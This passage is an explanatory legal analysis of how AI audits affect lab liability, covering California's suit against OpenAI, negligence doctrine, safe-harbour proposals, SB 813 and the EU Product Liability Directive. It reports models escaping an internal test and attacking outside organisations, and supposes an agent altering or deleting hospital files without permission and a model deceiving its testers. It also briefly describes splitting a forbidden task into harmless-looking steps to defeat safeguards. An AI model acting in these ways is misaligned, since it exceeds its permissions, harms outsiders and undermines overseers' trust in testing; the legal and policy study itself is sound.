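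The fines he seeks could be small for a company of OpenAI's size. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. The state's other demands seem more important. It wants OpenAI to change its practices, return money gained through unfair competition and give up profits from any misconduct.

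Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge every major lab had identified, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and published reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI argue that the danger was hard to foresee, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. Irregular's clients also had a different problem, since their models went through a connection that someone had left open. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

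Neither suit focuses on how to divide blame between a lab and an outside evaluator. California's complaint names only the two OpenAI entities, plus 100 unnamed defendants so that the state can add others later. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. ImmuniWeb notes that it is unsettled whether Irregular, the labs or both owe a legal duty to the breached organisations. In August, The Record asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action, and none of them responded.

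A court dividing the blame would need to know what each lab and Irregular had agreed. SC Media's commentary says AI testing contracts typically define a particular test and assume the environment works as both parties expect. It recommends recording which version ran in each test, how it was configured, who approved it and what changed later, as engineers do when they change a live system. For Anthropic's tests, such a record could show whether Irregular ignored an agreed requirement to keep the machines offline or Anthropic never made that requirement clear.

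## Does passing an audit protect a lab in court today?

In the United States, a favourable audit can help a lab defend itself against a claim for damages, but it doesn't bar the claim. How much it helps is uncertain, because no court appears to have ruled on the weight of an audit of a frontier AI model. The best guide is general tort law, which lets people sue for many kinds of harm without a contract with whoever caused it. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

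### Where an audit enters a negligence claim

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Suppose an auditor examines a lab's AI agent and reports no serious problem. Two months later, the agent corrupts a hospital's drug records, a patient receives the wrong medicine, and the patient sues the lab.

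Proving that the lab owed a duty of care would probably not be the patient's main difficulty. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone, including an AI developer, must take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable injury to people or damage to their property. If the auditor had warned that the agent sometimes altered files without permission, the lab could hardly argue that the accident was unforeseeable. A clean report would be weaker evidence for the lab than that warning would be against it, because labs publicly acknowledge many of their models' dangers.

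The hospital would have a harder case if it lost only money, since negligence law compensates purely financial losses in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's online database without destroying anything. The company has to spend heavily on investigating the threat and protecting itself, but existing tort law offers it no remedy. Some of the organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 may be in the same position, and a lab could then defeat their negligence claims without mentioning an audit.

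Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap. One precedent is a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known about the risk from the employee's past behaviour. By analogy, an audit that caught a model deceiving its testers could help create a duty the lab would not otherwise owe.

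The patient's case would mostly concern breach, meaning whether the lab failed to take reasonable care. The lab would offer the clean audit as evidence that it had been careful. OpenAI has already used a similar defence in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Its answer to the suit, quoted by Ramakrishnan, said the company had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release and that the model "passed that testing". An outside auditor's report would be more persuasive than a lab's own test results, but an audit of a chatbot would be poor evidence about an agent that can edit hospital files.

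The patient's lawyers could also question the auditor's independence. Ramakrishnan notes that former lab employees founded many of the leading outside testing organisations and that some of them probably still own shares in the labs. But the same ties could make it hard for the patient to find an expert willing to explain to a jury what was wrong with the audit.

To help victims with this problem, Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction, such as an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, should be enough to take a case to a jury, even with no other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the lab would then have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Under that rule, a thorough audit would become more valuable to labs, because a lab with no evidence of care would lose.

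The lab could also use the audit to dispute causation. Even if the lab had carelessly cut its own testing, the patient would ordinarily have to show that proper testing would more likely than not have prevented the accident. The lab could reply that a competent auditor had looked for such flaws and missed this one, so its own testers would probably have missed it too. That argument would be much weaker if the auditor had missed the flaw because the lab gave it too little evidence to examine.

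The same rule could help a lab that skipped an audit. If a good auditor would have had only a 40% chance of finding the flaw, the patient couldn't show that an audit would probably have prevented the injury.

### Why following the rules is not a complete defence

A company that follows its industry's usual practice has some evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find it negligent. This principle comes from *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather. A gale blew up within a day, and each tug lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have let its crew hear weather warnings in time to take shelter.

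Tug owners did not generally supply radios, but the court held the owner liable anyway. The court accepted that common practice is usually a good measure of reasonable care, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. A lab that used the same auditor and tests as its competitors could similarly be held liable if a cheap, effective test was available and none of them used it.

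The case also concerned inspections. The barges had leaked and their pumps had failed, although their owner claimed to have used due diligence to make them seaworthy. Judge Learned Hand's opinion found that the examinations of the pumps had been "perfunctory" and that adequate ones would have prevented the loss. The inspections therefore gave the owner no defence. A lab that relied on a short audit of a few documents and standard tests could face the same objection.

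Courts treat government rules much as they treat custom. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that, unless a legislature has decided otherwise, courts usually consider compliance with regulations "necessary, but not sufficient" to avoid liability. But a court will often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and failure to follow industry safety standards is also strong evidence. As audits become common or compulsory, skipping one may therefore hurt a lab in court more than passing one helps it.

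But a statutory violation counts in this way only if the statute aimed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Illinois's audit law concerns only catastrophic risks. If the lab had skipped an audit the law required, a court might decide the law was not meant to protect a single hospital patient. The patient could still argue that a careful lab would have had the audit done.

The case is harder if the lab and its auditor did everything that current science allows. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law can't deal with failures that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court can't name a precaution the lab should have taken. A state-of-the-art audit would then help a lab escape liability for the most novel accidents. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too high. Pennsylvania's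 supreme court reasoned this way about medicines in 2014, holding that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

Ramakrishnan has the better argument on the principle, since a lab can always delay a release. But the Pennsylvania example is extreme. A jury would find it harder to condemn the release of a model that benefited millions of people and had one rare, disastrous flaw.

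### Why courts give any credit for care

If a lab had to pay for every accident regardless of how careful it had been, an audit could no longer help it disprove negligence. This rule works badly as a way to make labs careful when an accident could bankrupt them. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it must choose between three safety programmes. The last column of the table adds each programme's cost to the developer's expected loss if it were always liable.

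| Safety programme | Cost ($m) | Chance of catastrophe | Expected total cost to the developer ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 |

A developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme, because it can't lose more than its $5 billion. But if a court would clear any developer that had run the advanced programme, that programme would cost $50 million in total, $10 million less than the basic one, and the developer would switch.

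Ramakrishnan says that a negligence rule would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these figures alone it wouldn't. Even if a court accepted nothing less and the comprehensive programme removed all risk of liability, its $200 million cost would leave the developer better off with the basic one. For society, however, moving from the basic to the comprehensive programme would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm for an extra $190 million.

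An audit could strengthen this incentive by showing a court which programme the developer ran. But if a cheap audit can make the basic programme look like the advanced one, the developer has no reason to pay for the advanced one.

### Relying on an expert or a contractor

A lab might also argue that it reasonably relied on the auditor's judgement. Under the general negligence standard, this depends on whether a careful company would have relied on that auditor for that question. A lab has a good argument if it hired specialists in biological weapons to test for that danger, gave them the model without its filters, and followed their advice. The argument fails if the lab withheld its own worrying test results or knew of a danger that the auditor missed.

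Relying on an expert is easiest to defend when the expert knows much more, as a surgeon knows more than a patient. A frontier lab usually knows more than its auditor, because it built the model and has the larger technical staff. It would struggle to argue that it couldn't have been expected to question a small audit firm.

American courts usually don't hold a client liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but they make exceptions, including for especially dangerous work and for some duties that protect the public. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a motorist's brakes failed and caused a collision about three months after a mechanic had overhauled them badly. She had no reason to suspect a fault, but the California Supreme Court held her liable because a car owner can't delegate the duty to keep the brakes in working order.

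It is unsettled whether a court would put the containment of a dangerous AI test in the same class. If it did, the labs that hired Irregular could be liable for its misconfigured test environment even if they chose and supervised the firm carefully. Even if it didn't, the labs could be liable for their own mistakes, such as Anthropic's failure to limit where its models could search.

An auditor takes over less of the work than a contractor such as the mechanic in *Maloney*, who did the repair. The auditor only checks work that remains the lab's responsibility. A court may accept an audit as evidence that the lab did its work well, but the audit doesn't transfer that work to the auditor.

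### When the report helps the victim

A critical report can leave a lab worse off in court than no report. Suppose the auditor had warned in March that the agent sometimes altered files without permission, and the lab released it unchanged in April. The injured patient could use the report to prove that the danger was foreseeable and that the lab knew about it. That knowledge may also expose the lab to punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation to punish reckless indifference to other people's rights.

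The lab's response to the warning would therefore matter a great deal. Kierans and colleagues report that when courts judge how much care a nuclear operator took, they consider whether it implemented audit recommendations as well as whether it complied with regulations. A lab doesn't have to accept every recommendation. If its engineers investigated the warning, found that it was mistaken and recorded their reasons, the record could support its defence, whereas a lab that ignored the report would have no such record to rely on.

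*Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, explains that information from audits and similar checks can help victims work out what caused their injuries and help companies learn which practices are defensible. It also quotes The Future Society, a nonprofit, on the danger of "liability-washing", in which companies seek outside audits to evade liability. Current negligence law limits this tactic, because the lab can't be sure that the auditor will find nothing.

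That uncertainty may discourage a lab from asking for a candid audit. Ramakrishnan argues that companies with dangerous products often have reasons not to investigate them, since any evidence they gather could help a future plaintiff. Regulators in other industries counteract this by requiring tests, but AI developers have faced fewer such requirements. Making labs liable regardless of fault would give them even more reason to avoid creating evidence that their models had caused harm.

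The argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives and the history of lawsuits over toxic substances, not on measurements of AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in outside evaluators and published embarrassing accounts of their own accidents, so fear of lawsuits hasn't stopped all openness. But nobody outside the labs can count the audits their lawyers advised against. A cautious lab could also hire an auditor but leave the most worrying questions out of the contract.

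Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators increase the penalties for labs that fail to have their risks investigated. A lab that wrongfully injured someone could owe extra damages if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable for the same failure. These penalties would give labs a reason to hire auditors without protecting audited labs from ordinary claims. Courts would have to enforce the competence and independence requirements strictly, though, or labs would buy the cheapest audit that avoided the penalty.

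### What lawyers can keep secret

Legal privilege, the right to withhold certain material from the other side, would protect only part of an audit. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied it to employees' answers to questions from company lawyers, but not to the underlying facts. A lab could therefore withhold its lawyer's memo about an audit, but an engineer might still have to testify about what the model did in the tests.

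A separate rule protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to create similar protection for an independent accountant's working papers. It reasoned that an auditor who certifies a company's public reports has a responsibility to the public as well as to the client. That reasoning would also fit an AI auditor whose conclusions outsiders rely on, but it would fit a private consultant less well.

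Hiring the investigator through a law firm doesn't guarantee secrecy either. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs an outside security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged for the report, but the court found that the bank would have obtained a very similar one for business reasons anyway. A lab would have even more trouble claiming that a yearly audit required by law was preparation for a lawsuit. Illinois lets labs publish a redacted report, but a court might still order them to show the full version to a victim's lawyers under a confidentiality order.

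Labs might respond by commissioning a frank review for their lawyers and a milder one for the public. Courts generally don't let a party use the helpful parts of privileged material while hiding the rest on the same subject. But if the public review was never privileged, a lab might be able to rely on it and keep the frank one secret, so victims would see only the milder review.

### The cases now in court

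Recent lawsuits may settle some of these questions, but the rulings reported so far come from early stages of the cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let some claims against a chatbot company proceed, including negligence and strict liability, according to National Law Review. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that the court was willing to consider the chatbot a product. Ramakrishnan cites a report that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will probably not decide what counts as enough testing.

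OpenAI is trying to end several other cases before a court examines its testing. Victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, or their families, claim that ChatGPT was partly responsible. OpenAI argued that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026). It also denied that ChatGPT is a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). On 25 November, it was still asking the court to dismiss amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

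Test reports could affect the argument about what OpenAI could have known. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a third party's crime usually relieves a company of liability only if the crime was unforeseeable. An audit that found that a model would help plan violence would make that kind of misuse easier to foresee, even if it revealed nothing about a particular user.

Other rulings have decided where cases will proceed. California has grouped many of its suits into one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Since most viable tort claims settle before judgment, a clear ruling on audits could take years.

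State governments can also sue labs. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over what they call unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa added a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In a false advertising case, an audit can support or contradict what the company told the public. A narrow audit could support a statement about one tested risk, but it would be poor evidence that a product was "trustworthy and reliable" in general.

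### The European Union's approach

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a company can be liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. A favourable audit is therefore no defence merely because it shows that the lab took care. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive expressly includes software such as AI systems, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. EU countries must apply it through their own laws.

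Compliance still matters, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider safety rules when deciding whether a product is defective, so a lab could use an audit to show that its model met them. This wouldn't settle the case, since a product can satisfy every specific rule and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect.

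As in American negligence law, evidence that a company broke the rules carries more weight than evidence that it complied. If the claimant shows that a product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The claimant could use an audit report that recorded the violation as proof. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect, so a lab that hid a bad audit could lose the case.

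The directive allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict it. An auditor's failure to find a flaw would not be enough, because the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the lab or its auditor knew. Another defence applies when a legal requirement caused the defect, but a lab couldn't use it merely because it had passed a required audit.

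Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it after OpenAI's models attacked its systems. The directive may also not cover a model that escapes during internal testing, since the model may not yet be on the market. Claims outside the directive depend on each country's fault law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to harmonise some of those rules, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. National law would therefore determine how much a lab's audit counts as evidence of care when a company in Hugging Face's position sues.

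## Should passing an audit reduce a lab's liability?

Legislators could give a good audit more weight in court than it has today. The case for this is strongest when audits are voluntary, because labs may want something in return for accepting them. It is much weaker once the law requires an audit, as Illinois law will from 2028. California considered giving certified developers an advantage in court, but the law it passed in September 2026 only treats an audit as relevant evidence.

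### Regulatory markets and private governance

The main safe-harbour proposal grew out of regulatory markets. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments decide which outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of those companies.) For example, a government that wanted to stop AI models from helping terrorists make biological weapons could ask a group of experts to license firms that test for this danger. The experts would judge whether a firm's tests justified high confidence in the models that passed. Labs would choose among the licensed firms by price and efficiency, so the firms would compete to develop better and cheaper tests.

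Hadfield and Clark want to combine governments' accountability to voters with industry bodies' technical skill. Governments struggle to write detailed technical rules for AI, and industry bodies don't answer to the public. In a regulatory market, the government would set the goal and specialists would work out how to reach it.

Because the scheme is compulsory, it doesn't need to reward labs for joining. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar but voluntary scheme that rewards labs with protection from lawsuits. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards. A lab that joined would have to meet one body's standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue it in tort over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. The body could withdraw this protection if the lab stopped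 complying. According to Weil, the nonprofit Fathom has turned the proposal into model legislation. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published the proposal.

### The case for a safe harbour

Ball wants certified labs to meet a higher standard of care than the law now requires, and few labs would volunteer for that without a reward. Some labs have invited outsiders in without being rewarded for it, but on the lab's own terms, as OpenAI did with Apollo Research. A certifier that could grant or withhold legal protection could more easily insist on different terms.

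A published standard would also be more predictable than a series of lawsuits. Ball argues that under current law, judges and juries with no particular expertise in AI would set the first real safety standards for frontier labs, based on whichever accidents reached court. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and he fears that a single bad ruling could set back the American industry while it competes with China.

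Litigation is expensive too. Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. Under the American programme for vaccine injuries, which replaces lawsuits with an administrative process, victims receive about 85%. But this comparison supports a compensation fund, which he doesn't propose for AI. A shield would save the legal fees, but the victim would get nothing from the lab.

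Ball's more basic objection is to making labs pay for what their customers do. People who lose money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he expects AI to become as basic to the economy as the telephone. Negligence law normally limits liability to foreseeable harm, but almost anything a person might do is a foreseeable use of human-level intelligence. Victims also tend to sue the richest company involved, whether or not it deserves the most blame. His example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that uses models from Alibaba and Anthropic. He thinks Anthropic would be by far the easiest target for a lawsuit, even if the start-up had been the careless one.

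The comparison with phone companies has a weakness, because a lab can train its model to refuse criminal requests and can watch for people who make them. Ball says only the developer can take primary responsibility for certain tasks, including monitoring for such requests and making the model resist tricks that defeat its safeguards. He would have certifiers rather than juries enforce these duties, so his case depends on how strict the certifiers would be.

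*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, presents a safe harbour as a compromise that labs should want, because courts could extend liability to AI even if no legislature acts. In one version, a lab that met recognised best practices would be protected from lawsuits, while a lab with a better idea could ignore them and rely on insurance. The essay concedes that courts might gradually erode this compromise, as they have earlier limits on liability.

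Another problem with letting labs choose is that a lab with dangerous products gains more from a certificate than a careful lab does, because it expects more lawsuits and so values the liability shield more. Labs would choose between certification and ordinary liability by comparing their own costs, and the strangers who might get hurt would have no say in what Ball describes as a kind of market test.

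### Claims the shield would leave open

Ball's shield covers only tort claims over customers' misuse of a model. A certified lab would still face:

- claims over its own use of its models, such as when a model escapes from an internal test and attacks outsiders;
- claims that it behaved deceitfully, recklessly or with gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse;
- claims under statutes, such as consumer protection and civil rights laws;
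- ordinary claims against any company, such as those of injured employees or visitors.

A certificate therefore wouldn't have protected OpenAI from a claim over the Hugging Face attack, which came from OpenAI's own test. It also wouldn't have blocked California's claim of unfair competition, which is based on a statute. It could have made a much bigger difference to the lawsuits over the shooting at Florida State University, because those concern what a user did.

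Misuse and malfunction will often be hard to tell apart. Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to tidy a hospital's files, and the agent deletes the drug records. The lab could call the vague instruction misuse, while an injured patient could call the deletion a malfunction. A scheme meant to reduce litigation could lead to many lawsuits over this distinction, especially as agents do more work without supervision.

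Ball also suggests weaker versions of the shield. It might apply only to incidents below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the lab would get either no protection or a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care. This would preserve the threat of lawsuits over accidents that are very large but that a rich lab could still pay for. Someone would have to estimate the damage before any trial had measured it, so he says the law would need to name a neutral third party to do this. A presumption could also replace the shield for incidents of every size, but he expects some labs would then not join.

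### How California's bill lost its protection for labs

Weil describes California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, as a bill that would have let developers earn a shield from tort liability. An early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered milder protection than that description suggests. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, provided the model or application was certified at the time of the injury. The victim could still have won by rebutting the presumption.

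Legislators later removed the presumption and the attorney general's role. Under the next plan, a new state commission would designate the certifiers, now called IVOs. The final version gave that job to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency.

Weil wrote on 29 July 2026 that SB 813 had failed in that year's session, but the bill later passed without its special protection for developers. The state Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on 30 August by 37 votes to none, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

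The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs. The law doesn't require any lab to hire an IVO.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), still affects liability, but probably only slightly, because courts could already consider an audit as evidence. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A victim would now find it harder to argue that the court should ignore the audit, but the law doesn't specify how much weight the court should give it.

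The provision also refers to a completed audit, whether or not the lab passed, so a victim could argue that a critical audit is relevant too. But the law doesn't make a lab liable solely for failing to comply with one of the standards.

California's scheme may test Ball's argument that labs need a legal incentive to hire IVOs. If many labs hire them without one, to reassure customers or protect their reputations, a liability shield will look less necessary.

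Connecticut enacted its own scheme in spring 2026, and Weil considers it the most advanced of the states' efforts. In a multi-year pilot, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Weil writes that certification by these IVOs would help companies in court without entirely shielding them from liability. That could describe a presumption of reasonable care or a rule like California's that only makes an audit relevant, and these would give a lab very different amounts of protection.

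### Would labs do only what earns the shield?

Weil objects that a shielded lab has little reason to do more than its certifier requires, even when an extra precaution would be worthwhile. Suppose a lab's engineers invent a new way to detect criminals who use its model. The certifier doesn't require it, but it would cost $5 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm. If the lab expects to pay for 30% of any harm, the invention saves it $6 million in liability, which is more than the invention costs. Under a full shield, it saves the lab nothing. Even a partial shield that halved the lab's expected share would reduce the saving to $3 million, leaving the lab no financial reason to use the invention. This matters most for precautions that nobody outside the lab has thought of, since no certifier could require them.

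Supporters of private certification expect competition to keep the standards current, so a certifier might soon add the invention to its requirements. Weil expects competition to make certifiers more lenient, because labs would choose and pay them. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies that gave risky securities good ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark cite the same agencies as a warning, but emphasise that governments didn't oversee the agencies and that the law protected them from liability for their errors. They also admit that competition could fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, because there would be too few clients to support several regulators.

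To discourage leniency, Ball would let the commission revoke a certifier's licence if the certifier oversaw one lab badly and a major accident followed. Every lab it had certified would then lose its protection, so labs would have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

Weil replies that the commission would need enough expertise to second-guess the certifiers and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government could create such a body, it would have much less need for private certifiers. Weil's argument goes too far for industries with many companies. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and checking someone else's tests is easier than inventing them. But his argument is stronger for frontier AI, where there are so few labs that the government might have to oversee as many certifiers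 as there are labs.

Revoking a certifier's licence may also be too severe a threat to carry out. If three labs shared a certifier, revocation after one lab's accident would expose the other two to lawsuits even if they had been careful, so officials might settle for a warning. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. He doesn't specify whether victims of the accident that led to the revocation could then sue. If the labs lost protection only for later accidents, those victims would still have to prove gross negligence or another exception.

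According to Weil, supporters' favourite example of successful private certification is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. UL began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, and Weil argues that it earned its reputation while it answered to them. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but a toaster's buyers are usually the people it might burn, so they want strict tests. Much of the harm from AI, however, would fall on people who never bought the product. Weil would restore the financial pressure that insurers put on UL by requiring labs to carry liability insurance.

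Ball expects labs to value a certificate because it would help their reputation with corporate customers, especially those in regulated industries. These customers would care about mistakes that could hurt their own business, but a bank choosing a model has little reason to pay more so that criminals can't use the same model against a hospital.

The exception for gross negligence is a better answer to Weil. A certified lab that ignored an obvious danger could still lose in court, so it would have some reason to do more than its certifier requires. But most failures of care are less extreme, and a court would be unlikely to call a lab grossly negligent just for not adopting the engineers' $5 million invention.

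Weil and the Hyperdimensional essay largely agree that liability does little to prevent catastrophes. According to the essay, managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. A liability shield therefore weakens deterrence more for smaller harms than for catastrophes, and even the limited version of Ball's shield would cover misuse that caused less than $500 million in damage.

### Five strengths of protection in one case

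Suppose a criminal uses a certified lab's model to break into a hospital's computers and alter its drug records. A patient receives the wrong medicine and suffers $10 million in harm. The criminal has disappeared, so the patient sues the lab for careless safeguards. Her best evidence is a message from one of the lab's engineers, who warned two months before the attack that a simple trick could defeat the safeguards. The lab did nothing, and the certifier's standard didn't require it to act.

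The table shows the usual form of each protection, though a legislature could change the details.

| Protection | What the patient must prove | What the lab must prove | Value of the engineer's warning | What she can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | The lab owed her a duty of care, was careless and caused her injury | Nothing, but it can offer the audit as evidence | May outweigh the audit | Up to $10 million |
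| Rebuttable presumption of care | The same, with enough evidence of carelessness to overcome the presumption | It held a valid certificate | May overcome the presumption | Up to $10 million |
| Affirmative defence | The same as with evidence only | It met the conditions of the defence, such as following the certifier's standard | Little, if the lab followed the standard | Nothing if the lab proves its defence |
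| Damages cap of $2 million | The same as with evidence only | It qualifies for the cap | The same as with evidence only | Up to $2 million |
| Full immunity, except for gross negligence | The lab was grossly negligent and caused her injury | It held a valid certificate and the immunity covers this kind of claim | Helps only if it shows gross negligence | Nothing, unless the exception applies |

A rebuttable presumption may help the lab less than it seems to, because the patient has to prove carelessness anyway. If any credible evidence can rebut the presumption, the engineer's message is probably enough, and the trial continues much as it would have without the certificate. If the statute requires unusually strong evidence, the patient could still lose. She may also never find the message, which is in the lab's files, if the court can dismiss her case before the lab has to hand over documents.

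A presumption of care also makes little sense if the auditor never checked how careful the lab was. An AAL-1 audit is too shallow to show that a lab was careful, but a court would have to presume that it was.

An affirmative defence lets the lab win even if the patient proves her whole case. The lab has to prove that it followed the standard, but whether it was careful no longer matters. It could admit that it ignored the engineer's warning and still win, so Weil's objection applies fully. The patient's best response would be to show that the lab didn't meet the defence's conditions, for example because it hid the warning from its auditor or changed the model after the audit.

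A damages cap limits what the lab pays without changing how fault is decided. The patient can use the warning just as she could without the cap, but if she wins, the lab pays $2 million instead of $10 million. The cap makes the lab's costs more predictable and doesn't weaken its incentive to prevent injuries with damages below $2 million. For larger injuries, the patient bears the rest of the loss. The $500 million figure in Ball's proposal determines which incidents the shield covers, not how much a victim can recover, so it isn't a damages cap.

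Full immunity can end the case earliest. A court might dismiss the patient's claim before she could see the lab's internal documents, which she would need to show gross negligence. Ball's full safe harbour is closest to full immunity, although it covers only misuse.

In a state that already requires audits, labs don't need a reward for having one, so the strongest argument for treating an audit as more than evidence no longer applies. A legislature could still offer a presumption of care to labs that volunteer for a deeper audit than the law requires, and limit it to the dangers the auditor examined. In the patient's case, the lab would then benefit only if the auditor had tested the model's safeguards against hacking and the lab had disclosed the engineer's warning.

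## Can people harmed by an audited AI system sue the auditor?

In the United States, someone who is physically injured because an auditor carelessly missed a flaw has a plausible claim against the auditor, but someone who only loses money usually has a much weaker one. No court appears to have decided either kind of claim against an auditor of frontier AI, and in 2024 NTIA listed auditors' liability to the public among the questions that still needed an answer. The main difficulty is showing that the auditor owed the victim a duty of care, because the auditor's contract is with the lab and the victim may never have heard of the auditor. Courts once rarely let anyone sue over careless work without privity, the relationship between the parties to a contract.

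Suppose a lab hires an auditor to check whether its safeguards stop criminals from using a model for cyberattacks. Researchers have known for a year that some models will carry out a forbidden task if the user splits it into harmless-looking steps. The auditor doesn't test for this weakness and reports that the safeguards are effective. Criminals then split an attack into such steps and use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Doctors can't open a patient's scans, and she suffers brain damage that warrants $8 million in compensation. The hospital loses $20 million. The lab's insurer, which had set a low premium after reading the audit report, has to pay claims against the lab. The patient, the hospital and the insurer might all want to sue the auditor.

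### Why the kind of loss matters

Two opinions by Benjamin Cardozo, a judge on New York's highest court, help explain why American law treats injuries and financial losses differently. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a car's defective wooden wheel collapsed and injured the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. Cardozo let him sue the manufacturer anyway, because a carelessly made car would obviously endanger lives and the manufacturer knew that people other than the dealer would use it.

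In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), accountants certified the balance sheet of an insolvent rubber importer. They supplied 32 copies, so they knew other people would read it. Ultramares, a lender, relied on the certificate and lost money when the importer collapsed. Judge Cardozo held that the lender couldn't sue the accountants for negligence, though it could still try to prove fraud. He feared that otherwise a careless slip might expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

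The fear of unlimited liability makes sense for a balance sheet, which any number of lenders might read, while a defective wheel can hurt only a few people. But one flaw in a popular AI model could injure thousands, so judges might worry about unlimited liability in injury cases too.

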